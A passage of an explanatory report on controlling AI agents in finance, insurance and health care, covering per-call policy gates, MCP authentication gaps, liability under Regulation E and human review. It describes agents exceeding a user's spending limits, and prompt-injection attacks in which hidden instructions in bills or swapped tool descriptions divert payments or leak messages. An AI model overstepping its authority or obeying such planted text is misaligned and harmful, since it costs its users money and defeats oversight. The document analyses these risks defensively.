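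The last row of the table shows that a limit doesn't fully state an agent's authority. Sharma and colleagues note that a $500 cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. A $5,000 limit doesn't authorize the insurer's agent to pay $4,900 for damage worth $4,200.

A proposed system, PAuth, sends the user's task to each server, which uses a language model to translate it into the exact call it should receive. Signed values from other servers supply amounts the user didn't state. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. It depends on the task being unambiguous and every server translating it correctly. It also gives each server the whole task, which may conflict with the minimum necessary standard if a clinician's request includes details that one of the servers doesn't need.

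### Tests of per-call enforcement

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits before the orders reach the market. The controls apply whether a person or a program placed the order. Insurers appear to have no equivalent rule for claim payments.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into automatic checks. A language model reads the policy once and proposes rules, ordinary code tests the rules for defects, and a gate applies the surviving rules to every tool call without using a model. On a simulated airline help desk, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed something broke the policy without the gate, compared with 2.6% with it. In a retail version, the gate reduced the figure from 30.8% to 6.9%.

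Defects were common enough to concern a firm that lets a model write its rules. In the airline test, the code rejected or repaired 36.7% of the proposed rules because they could not work. One rule required the agent to verify the customer before doing anything, which blocked the tools for verifying customers.

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on simulated banking tasks in which hidden instructions told the agent to send money to an attacker. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it, in 288 attempts. The main rule allowed payments only to recipients that the user had named or had paid before. In 8 attempts the agent still diverted money to a previous recipient, which the rule permits. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the gate and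 79.2% without it.

The insurer would face the same trade-off. A repair shop it has never paid looks much like an attacker's account, because in both cases the bank details come from the invoice. Sending first payments to a handler would solve most of the problem.

Some policies are hard to turn into code, such as a rule that the agent must treat a claimant's hardship sympathetically. For rules written only as text, Shang and colleagues trained a separate model to judge each proposed call. It let forbidden calls through in about 8% of the hostile cases, compared with 13% to 15% when the agent judged its own calls, and it blocked 6% to 7% of the legitimate ones. For a fixed dollar limit, an ordinary comparison of two numbers is better, and Shang and colleagues agree that firms can use complete coded checks directly. Every violation in their test could be detected from a single call, so the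 results don't show how well the model would catch a settlement split into several payments.

### Servers that don't check the caller

All of these methods fail if the server doesn't identify the caller. In a May 2026 review that predates the current version of MCP, the NSA observes that many implementations omit authentication and that those with it often don't distinguish between roles, such as users who may read data and users who may delete it. The NSA also describes a GitHub server whose users gave its tools blanket access, so a compromised tool could copy private files into a public project.

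*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the study sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that its owner had meant to keep internal. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of the 414 servers it audited lacked OAuth.

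Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. That result probably doesn't describe banks well, because strict company access controls kept the researchers from testing another 316 servers, and a bank's servers would more likely belong to that group.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.4% of 6,137 servers had missing authorization or reused an earlier approval without checking that the request came from the same caller. Internal servers can have this problem too. If a senior handler logged in to such a claims server at 9:00 to approve a $30,000 settlement, a junior handler's agent could then pay claims with the senior handler's authority. MCP now requires a token with every request when a server uses authorization, which should help, but a server could still keep one user's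 login to the claims system and use it for everyone.

### Tools that change after approval

A firm usually approves a tool once, based on its name, description and inputs. The NSA warns that a server the firm already trusts can often gain new capabilities or data access without anyone approving the change. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, then replaced that description with hidden instructions after its second use. The instructions led the client to leak messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

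A change to a tool can cause a legal problem even if it isn't malicious. Suppose a hospital approves a vendor's tool, `get_medications`, for its referral agent because the tool returns a patient's current prescriptions. The vendor later updates the tool so that it also returns diagnoses and visit notes. The tool's name, scope and token stay the same, but the agent now receives more than the hospital decided it needed.

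The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only partly addresses changes to a server's list of tools after approval. Servers that support change notices should send them, but only to clients that have subscribed, and MCP doesn't require the client to ask for approval again. MCP also added a field that tells clients how long they may reuse a stored copy of the list, so a client may learn of a change late.

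The hospital can store a hash of each tool's definition when it approves the tool and, if the hash later changes, block the tool until someone has reviewed it. This would catch a new description or input, but it would miss the change to `get_medications` if the vendor altered only the code behind the tool. To guard against that, the hospital can run its own copy of the server and choose when to update it, or discard any returned fields that it hasn't approved.

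## When the agent acts for the customer

A bank customer who asks an AI agent to pay household bills has picked software the bank never tested. Unlike the insurer with its claims agent, the bank can't set the agent's limits, choose its tools or read its transcript. The bank still has its usual duties to the customer, including refunding unauthorized payments, but whether it owes a refund depends on who legally made the payment.

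### Who bears the loss

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50. The cap is usually $500 for a customer who waits longer. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is no cap on losses after those 60 days.

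The caps apply only to unauthorized transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the regulation's text with its official commentary, defines these as transfers initiated "by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But if the customer "furnished the access device" to someone, that person's transfers count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account, so a password counts.

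The commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave. If a customer lends a son a debit card to withdraw $100 and he takes $400, the customer is liable for the whole $400.

Suppose the bank customer gives the agent the online banking password and tells it to pay household bills of up to $300 each.

| What the agent does | Who probably bears the loss |
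|---|---|
| Misreads a $180 electricity bill and pays $1,800 | The customer, who now has a credit with the electricity company |
| Buys a $650 furnace service plan | The customer |
| Follows an instruction hidden in a fake bill and sends $900 to a thief | Unsettled |
| Sends $200 to the wrong company after the customer told the bank to refuse the agent's payments | Probably the bank |

### Whether software is a "person"

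Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so software is not a person. An unauthorized transfer has to come from a person other than the consumer, so a claim for a refund of the $650 fails if only the customer and a program were involved. The customer could argue that handing a password to software doesn't trigger the exception, which covers only a person who received the access device, but the claim would already have failed under the main definition.

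There are two more plausible readings. On the first, the agent is the customer's tool and the customer made the payment. On the second, the customer gave the password to another person, the company that runs the agent, and the commentary about the family member applies. The customer bears the $650 loss on both readings.

When a customer withdraws an agent's permission to make payments, who bears the loss may depend on who made them. If the company made them, the customer's notice to the bank ends the exception, and the bank bears the loss on later payments. If the customer made them through a tool, it's unclear whether the notice has any effect. Changing the password is safer, and the bank then doesn't have to tell the agent's logins from the customer's.

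*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls the question of whether the customer or the bank is liable "largely settled" against the customer. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, is a little more cautious, saying consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, thinks agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Regulation E's text favors Goodwin's view, but Lande's worry has some weight because the bank has to prove in court that a payment was authorized, even when the customer denies ever having connected an agent. A customer's carelessness also doesn't raise the caps on what they can owe.

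Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

**The tricked agent.** The commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device by fraud. That covers a thief who tricks the agent into revealing the password and then logs in. The thief in the table never had the password but tricked the agent into sending $900. A customer who is fooled into sending money usually gets nothing back under Regulation E, because the customer initiated the transfer, and the bank can argue that fooling the customer's tool is no different. The customer can answer that the thief used the agent much as a thief uses a stolen card. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

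A customer may instead have a claim against the company that makes the agent. Regulation E's definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. According to the Oklahoma Bankers Association (2022), the CFPB concluded in 2021 that this can include a payment app that issues its own login and has no agreement with the customer's bank. An AI company whose app takes payment orders could fit that description. A company whose agent only types the customer's password into the bank's website has a better argument that it did not issue an access device.

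### Credit cards, businesses and Europe

A customer who pays by credit card can also dispute the charge. Goodwin explains that a card payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the customer can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and this might apply to the furnace plan. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine expects such disputes to create costs for merchants and card issuers, since people will contest purchases that are merely disappointing, such as a flight with too many connections.

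Business payments fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure, such as a digital signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order that passes it generally binds the business even if nobody there authorized it. The business can avoid this by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems. That is very hard to prove when an agent holds the company's signing key.

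Article 4A lets the business instruct its bank in writing to accept no order above, say, $10,000 without a second approval. A bank that ignores a valid instruction can't rely on the security procedure to hold the business to the payment. Regulation E gives consumers no equivalent right, so the consumer's $300 limit binds only the agent.

UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must pass two different kinds of check from among something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. If an agent tried to pay €1,800 for electricity on behalf of a customer in Dublin, the customer would see that figure on a phone before the money left. If the bank skips strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an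 unauthorized payment unless the customer committed fraud.

This protection makes the agent less convenient, since an agent that needs a fingerprint can't pay bills overnight. Banks may skip the check for small amounts and for payees on a list the customer has approved, which would suit regular household bills. The check does little to protect a customer who approves every prompt without reading it.

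Britain also makes banks reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending bank transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. The rules cover cases where a fraudster deceives the consumer. If the fraudster used hidden text that only the agent read, a bank could argue that the consumer was not deceived.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants and banks evidence of what a customer allowed. The evidence is a mandate, a set of terms signed with a private key that ordinarily stays on the customer's device. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, discusses two kinds:

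- An Intent Mandate covers purchases the agent will make while the customer is away. It can include a restatement of the request in ordinary words, the permitted merchants or products, and an expiry date.
- A Cart Mandate covers one purchase, with its items, price and payee. The merchant signs the cart first, which commits it to the price, and then the customer signs.

AP2 also has a Payment Mandate, which shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

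A mandate would help a bank most when a customer denies having authorized any agent, because the customer's key signed the permission. It would also expose tampering, since the signature no longer matches if someone changes the payee after the customer signs. FBT Gibbons presents this as a defense against prompt injection, but it only covers changes made after signing. If the agent took the thief's account number from the fake bill and the customer signed the resulting cart, the signature is valid and the $900 still goes to the thief. The signature also can't prove that the customer read the terms or was holding the phone.

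Limits written in ordinary words are another weak point. "Pay my usual household bills" may or may not cover a furnace service plan. A card network could automatically check a payment against a maximum amount, but not against a phrase like that.

Even a precise limit may not get the customer a refund. If the mandate caps each payment at $300 and the agent spends $650, the mandate proves that the agent exceeded its authority, but Regulation E's commentary leaves the loss with the customer in exactly that case. The customer could argue that the mandate gave the bank notice that larger payments were unauthorized. But the commentary refers to notice that a person's transfers are "no longer authorized", which fits a full withdrawal of permission better than a limit. A refund would therefore more likely depend on the card network's rules or the AI company's terms. FBT Gibbons predicts that these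 private arrangements will decide such disputes long before courts or legislatures do.

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its requests to a merchant's website, so the merchant can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token issued for one agent, which the customer can cancel without canceling the card. Both would help identify the agent, but they cover card payments, not the bank customer's agent, which logs in to a checking account with a password. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that agents may start using new payment systems with fewer protections than today's.

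### Banks that turn agents away

In October 2026 several large US banks refused to let customers' agents make payments. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi lets no outside agent log in to an account or make transactions, though customers can still give some data companies read-only access. Bank of America will limit agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorize, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase cited the risk of "rogue agents" and is building its own tools.

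The banks have a commercial motive too. A month earlier Meta had launched Muse, an AI assistant for consumers, and banks worry that such agents will move idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The security concerns are still valid, because an agent that holds a customer's password can do whatever the customer can. But a bank that only wanted to prevent fraud could let agents pay existing bills while blocking payments to new payees.

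*AI Agent Liability*, a blog post (Inteligencia, 2026), reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now have terms that hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. If the customer gave the agent the password, such a term mostly repeats Regulation E. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids agreements that waive its protections, so the term can't go further than that and would not settle the case of the hidden instruction.

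Regulators have reacted mostly in private. Albu reports that they welcomed the restrictions and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorize agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that in December regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies are unfair. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

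### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The only federal appeals court ruling so far on blocking a customer's agent concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon in the customer's account. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

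Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon, relying on a precedent in which a company had kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization. The court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon.

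The way the assistant works affected the result. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Ropes & Gray warns that the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers, as an agent that pays bills overnight might well do.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and it limited its holding to access under the anti-hacking law. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left tort claims open. A bank can't simply apply the ruling to Regulation E, although the court's reasoning fits the view that a customer who pays through an agent has made the payment.

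The court noted in a footnote that companies can still forbid agents in their terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, whom Amazon might now sue instead of Perplexity. Suing customers is unattractive for a retailer and even more so for a bank, so blocking the agent by technical means is the more realistic remedy.

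In September 2026, after the court left its ruling in place a second time, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

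No general US rule appears to require a customer's agent to identify itself to a firm, or the firm to recognize the agent. A standard way to do both, such as a delegation token that shows the customer and the agent separately, would help agents and firms. A bank could then log which payments the agent made, cap them, and cut off the agent without locking out the customer.

### The unfinished right to bank data

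Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data. The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" who acts for an individual. The CFPB relied on that definition in October 2024 when it required banks to share data, free of charge, with companies that customers had authorized. The data included what a company needs to start a payment from the account, so the maker of an AI agent could have arranged payments without holding the customer's password.

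The CFPB's open-banking rule never took effect in practice. Banks sued, the CFPB decided to rewrite it, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing it in the meantime. The CFPB has asked whether "representative" should cover only those who owe the customer a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty), which few AI companies would accept. In August 2026 the administration was reviewing a proposed replacement, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). The CFPB was also moving to let banks charge for access, according to *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026). Either banks or financial technology companies seem likely to sue, depending on the fees. Until a new rule takes effect, an agent's access to bank data depends mostly on contracts between banks and data companies.

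The EU and the UK have for years required banks to give a licensed payment company access to a customer's account if the customer consents. A bank may refuse only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud, and the company must identify itself to the bank. An AI company that wanted its agent to pay bills in Dublin would need such a license or a licensed partner, but a bank could not refuse it access merely because it is an AI company.

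### Patients' agents and the end of HIPAA protection

US hospitals have much less freedom than banks to refuse a customer's agent. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records, usually within 30 days, and patients can have the hospital send an electronic copy to someone else (45 CFR 164.524). Certified record software must also let patients connect apps of their choice through FHIR, a standard that divides a chart into separate parts, such as medications, allergies and test results.

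Suppose a patient wants an AI agent to check a new prescription against older ones. The agent's app sends the patient to the hospital's login page, where the patient signs in and approves access. The hospital's server then issues the app a token with scopes such as `patient/MedicationRequest.read`. The agent never receives the password. The hospital's log can identify the app, and the patient can cancel its access without affecting other apps.

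Many apps request a patient's whole chart when the medication list would be enough. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't apply when a hospital gives patients their own records, so only the patient can narrow the request.

HIPAA stops protecting a patient's records once they reach an app that the patient chose and whose maker does not work for the hospital. The hospital isn't responsible for what the maker then does with the records, and the Department of Health and Human Services has said that a hospital may not refuse to send them because it distrusts how the app will use them. It can refuse a connection that would endanger its own systems. If the hospital itself offers the app through a vendor, the vendor is normally a business associate and HIPAA continues to apply. Two patients could therefore put the same questions to the same model, and HIPAA would protect only the one who used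 the hospital's app.

Other laws cover part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorized disclosures. Neither gives patients HIPAA's full set of rights.

Hospitals that copied the banks' approach could also break the rules against information blocking, which prohibit unreasonable interference with access to electronic health records. The HTI-5 rule proposed in December 2025 would state expressly that access includes automated means such as autonomous AI systems.

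### A claimant's agent

Insurers can expect to hear from agents too. If the person whose car was damaged sends an agent to negotiate, the insurer must still investigate promptly and settle fairly, but it also has to know that the agent is authorized to accept a $4,200 settlement. The agent's own message can't create apparent authority, so the simplest solution is for the claimant to confirm the settlement before the insurer pays.

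Licensing may also limit what the agent's maker can offer. Most states require a license for public adjusters, who charge policyholders to negotiate their claims. An AI company that charges for negotiating with a policyholder's own insurer comes close to that description, though the company could argue that its software did the negotiating.

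## Human review and the duty to supervise

Three people at the insurer might each say they oversee its claims agent. A handler clicks a button before the agent pays a $6,000 settlement. A manager is responsible for the small-claims business, sets the agent's limits and can switch it off. An auditor draws 60 settled claims each January and checks the amounts. People call all three roles human oversight, but a rule that requires one often doesn't require the others.

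Requiring approval before payment can stop a single bad payment. Supervision is a continuing duty to run the business so that bad payments are rare, and a supervisor can meet it without looking at every claim. An audit comes too late to stop a payment, but it can find a fault that people miss when they review claims one at a time, such as an agent that always pays too little for paint work.

| Sector | Approval beforehand | Supervision | Audit afterward |
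|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | Most written messages to many retail investors | FINRA Rule 3110 | Yearly reviews and tests |
| Banks | No general rule for agents | Guidance on outside vendors; general duty to operate safely | Internal audit |
| Insurers | No general rule for agents | NAIC model bulletin, in states that adopted it | Internal audit; state market conduct exams |
| Health plans | A clinician must review medical denials | A medical director, for Medicare Advantage plans | Government audits |

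### What a broker's supervisor must review

The securities rules are the most detailed. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a broker's written procedures to cover the types of business the firm engages in, as well as the people it must supervise. The duty therefore applies when an AI agent enters customers' orders, even though the agent isn't one of those people.

A registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA, must review all of a firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. The review can happen after the trade, and the firm may use a risk-based system, in which the principal looks closely at the trades most likely to break a rule and skips detailed review of the rest. A principal could therefore check an agent's riskiest orders the next morning and still comply.

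Similar rules apply to messages. A firm that doesn't review all its letters and emails before sending them must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. These conditions assume that a person writes the message. Training the representative doesn't change what an agent writes, so the firm would need to test the agent's messages instead. The firm's records must also show who prepared each outgoing message and who reviewed it. If an agent wrote a message and nobody read it, the rule doesn't make clear whom to name as the preparer, and there would be no reviewer to name.

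FINRA requires prior approval for most retail communications, which are written messages to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. One chatbot reply to one customer is normally correspondence and needs no prior approval. If the chatbot gives hundreds of customers the same answer about a bond fund, it is harder for the firm to argue that each reply is separate correspondence.

Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, report to the people they supervise, or depend on them for pay. Firms must also guard against conflicts that arise from the revenue a supervised person generates. A manager whose bonus depends on an AI agent's sales has much the same conflict, even though the agent can't fire the manager.

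A principal may delegate some message review to unregistered people but remains ultimately responsible for it. FINRA also allows AI tools for this kind of review, so one model can check another model's emails, but a registered human still has to show that the checking works.

In December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms consider supervisory processes specific to each agent's type and scope, including where to put a "human in the loop", a person who must act before the agent can proceed. It didn't specify where. Ordinary supervision may not be enough because, according to Ruppert, agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A new representative told to wire a widow's savings abroad will probably ask someone about it, but a supervisor can't count on an agent to do the same.

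FINRA's newest report suggests access limits, logs and shutdown authority for AI agents. According to Almazora, it also highlights a much stricter practice for private credit funds, in which a principal approves every customer's purchase beforehand. FINRA seems to want that kind of approval for products that are hard to value and sell, whether a person or an agent places the order.

### Bank guidance and the gap for agents

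The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance under which US banks had managed their models. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance describes how a bank should test a model before using it, monitor it afterward and subject it to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to force a change.

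A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank's agent reads a loan applicant's bank statements, requests a conventional credit score, interprets it and recommends a decision, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The bank still has to choose controls for the agent, and under the footnote it should rely on its own risk management practices to do so.

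The guidance is weak even for the models it covers, which makes the exclusion less important. It is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. According to the OCC, the three agencies planned a further joint publication.

The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties has no such exclusion. Under it, a bank should investigate a vendor before signing, negotiate suitable contract terms, monitor the vendor's work and plan for the end of the relationship, and the bank remains responsible for whatever the vendor does in its name. The guidance covers the company that rents the bank a model and the operator of an outside MCP server, including the logs they hold. It doesn't help much with an agent the bank built itself.

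In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that addresses agents. The bulletin announcing it, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that phrase to mean AI, following an executive order from earlier in the fall. OCC (2026) would classify an agent by the possible consequences of its failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

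The OCC's framework covers both a human in the loop and a human "on the loop", who watches the agent and can intervene. The OCC says higher-consequence uses may need more direct oversight, but the choice depends on the case. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

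*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now ask about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank that can't answer a question about its kill switch hasn't necessarily broken a rule, but few banks would want to be in that position during an examination.

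Britain is clearer about which human is responsible. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that their obligations for agentic AI remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). British financial firms must assign important areas of responsibility to named senior managers, so the regulator could look up who was responsible for the area in which an insurer's agent worked. It can penalize a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

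### How insurance departments examine oversight

Under the NAIC's model bulletin, which about half the states have adopted, an insurer should have a written program for its AI systems and make senior management responsible for it, accountable to the board. Controls should be proportionate to the risk, which depends partly on how far humans are involved in the final decision. An agent that settles claims alone therefore needs stronger controls than one that advises a claims handler, but the bulletin doesn't require a person to approve any particular decision. Insurers should also investigate their AI vendors and, where appropriate, obtain contractual rights to audit them.

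The December 2025 draft of the examiners' tool that states have been trying out has four optional exhibits (NAIC, *2025 Fall National Meeting*, 2025). The first covers the number of AI models the insurer has in each area of its business, such as underwriting or claims. The second covers governance, the third high-risk models and the fourth the data they use. An examiner can stop after the first if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only where the risk is low.

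Examiners using the draft could overlook an agent for two reasons. The third exhibit relies on the insurer's own assessment of which models are high-risk, though an examiner may ask how the insurer made it. In the first, the insurer reports how many models affect consumers or have a material financial impact, and how many it introduced in the past year. These counts don't show whether a person approves the results. Three claims agents built on one model could appear as a single model with a consumer impact, even if one of them pays claims without review.

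At a meeting on the draft in November 2025, Eric Ellsworth of the consumer group Checkbook Health asked who is in charge when an AI system issues a determination. The chair, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner Michael Humphreys, suggested returning to the question later. Trade groups opposed a new model law, and Humphreys said the pilot might help identify gaps that such a law could fill.

### Denials that a clinician must decide

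Health coverage has the clearest requirement for human approval before a decision. A Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides Medicare benefits, must have a physician or other suitable professional review a request before denying it as medically unnecessary (42 CFR 422.566(d)). The reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field of medicine. The plan must also employ a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of such decisions.

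The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services told plans in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A plan can't end a patient's nursing home coverage just because software predicted that similar patients recover in 17 days.

Several states have gone further:

- California's law, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another competent licensed professional deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.
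- Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Texas prohibits the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

The Texas wording is the hardest for agents. Suppose an agent summarizes a 300-page chart for the reviewing physician, who reads only the summary and denies the request. If the summary omitted a note that supported treatment, the patient could argue that the agent partly made the decision. The plan would respond that the physician made it and the summary was clerical help. State laws like these generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, and federal rules mostly override them for Medicare Advantage.

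These laws apply to denials. An agent may approve care without a clinician's review, because a wrong approval costs the plan money but rarely harms the patient.

HIPAA requires much less supervision of vendors than these rules require from clinicians. A hospital must have a contract with each business associate, but it doesn't have to monitor the associate's safeguards. If the hospital learns of a pattern of violations by an associate, it must take reasonable steps to end them or, if that fails, end the contract where feasible. A January 2025 proposal would require each associate to certify its technical safeguards in writing every year.

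### Who MCP's human is

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, which is closest to approval beforehand. It also recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before sending them. For the car claim, the handler would see the claim number and the $4,200, which is better than seeing only a button labeled "Allow".

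However, the human in MCP is whoever is using the client. The specification doesn't require that person to be a registered principal, a physician or a handler with authority over the amount. Often it is the same person who gave the agent the task. A representative who approves an order proposed by their own agent is checking their own work, which is fine as a safeguard against mistakes but isn't the independent review that FINRA requires.

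The server can also request confirmation, but the core protocol provides no proof that a person sent the reply. For approvals the law requires, it is safer for the claims system to have its own approval screen with its own login, and to refuse payment until the right person has approved it there.

A client could try to ask for human approval only when a tool is dangerous. MCP lets a server annotate a tool, for example as read-only, but requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The firm therefore has to keep its own list of tools that need approval.

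### Evidence on whether approval works

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of the permission requests they saw. These users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A regulator would want to know how many of the harmful requests users caught, which the figure doesn't show.

Experiments with planted errors give some evidence of how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%. These were trained specialists who could see the image,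 so they had more information than a claims handler who sees only an amount and an approval button.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a target object missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading invoices is a different task, but a reviewer may similarly get worse at finding an agent's mistakes as the agent improves and its mistakes become rarer.

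A human check can lower accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better. Today's systems are stronger than the ones tested, so there are probably now more tasks where adding a person hurts. But review also makes someone accountable for the decision. A physician who denies care can lose their license, and the patient can question them about the denial.

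### The rapid denials at Cigna

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for the procedure. It passed mismatches to a doctor, who could sign many denials at once. According to ProPublica, the doctors did not open the patients' files.

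Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it applied to common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments, and that patients had already received the care. It also said the system sped up payment to doctors.

Both accounts could be accurate. If a written policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis, comparing two codes takes a second and a doctor's training adds little. But then the list determines the outcome, and the doctor's signature suggests a judgment that nobody made. Whether the signature was enough depends on the plan's terms and the law. Patients who sued in California argued that their plan promised a decision by a medical director, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed.

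Language model agents make cursory review harder to detect. PxDx used a matching rule that anyone could read and dispute, but an agent can write a fluent, specific explanation for each denial. A batch that a doctor approved in seconds may then look as if someone had considered every case.

### What a record of approval should contain

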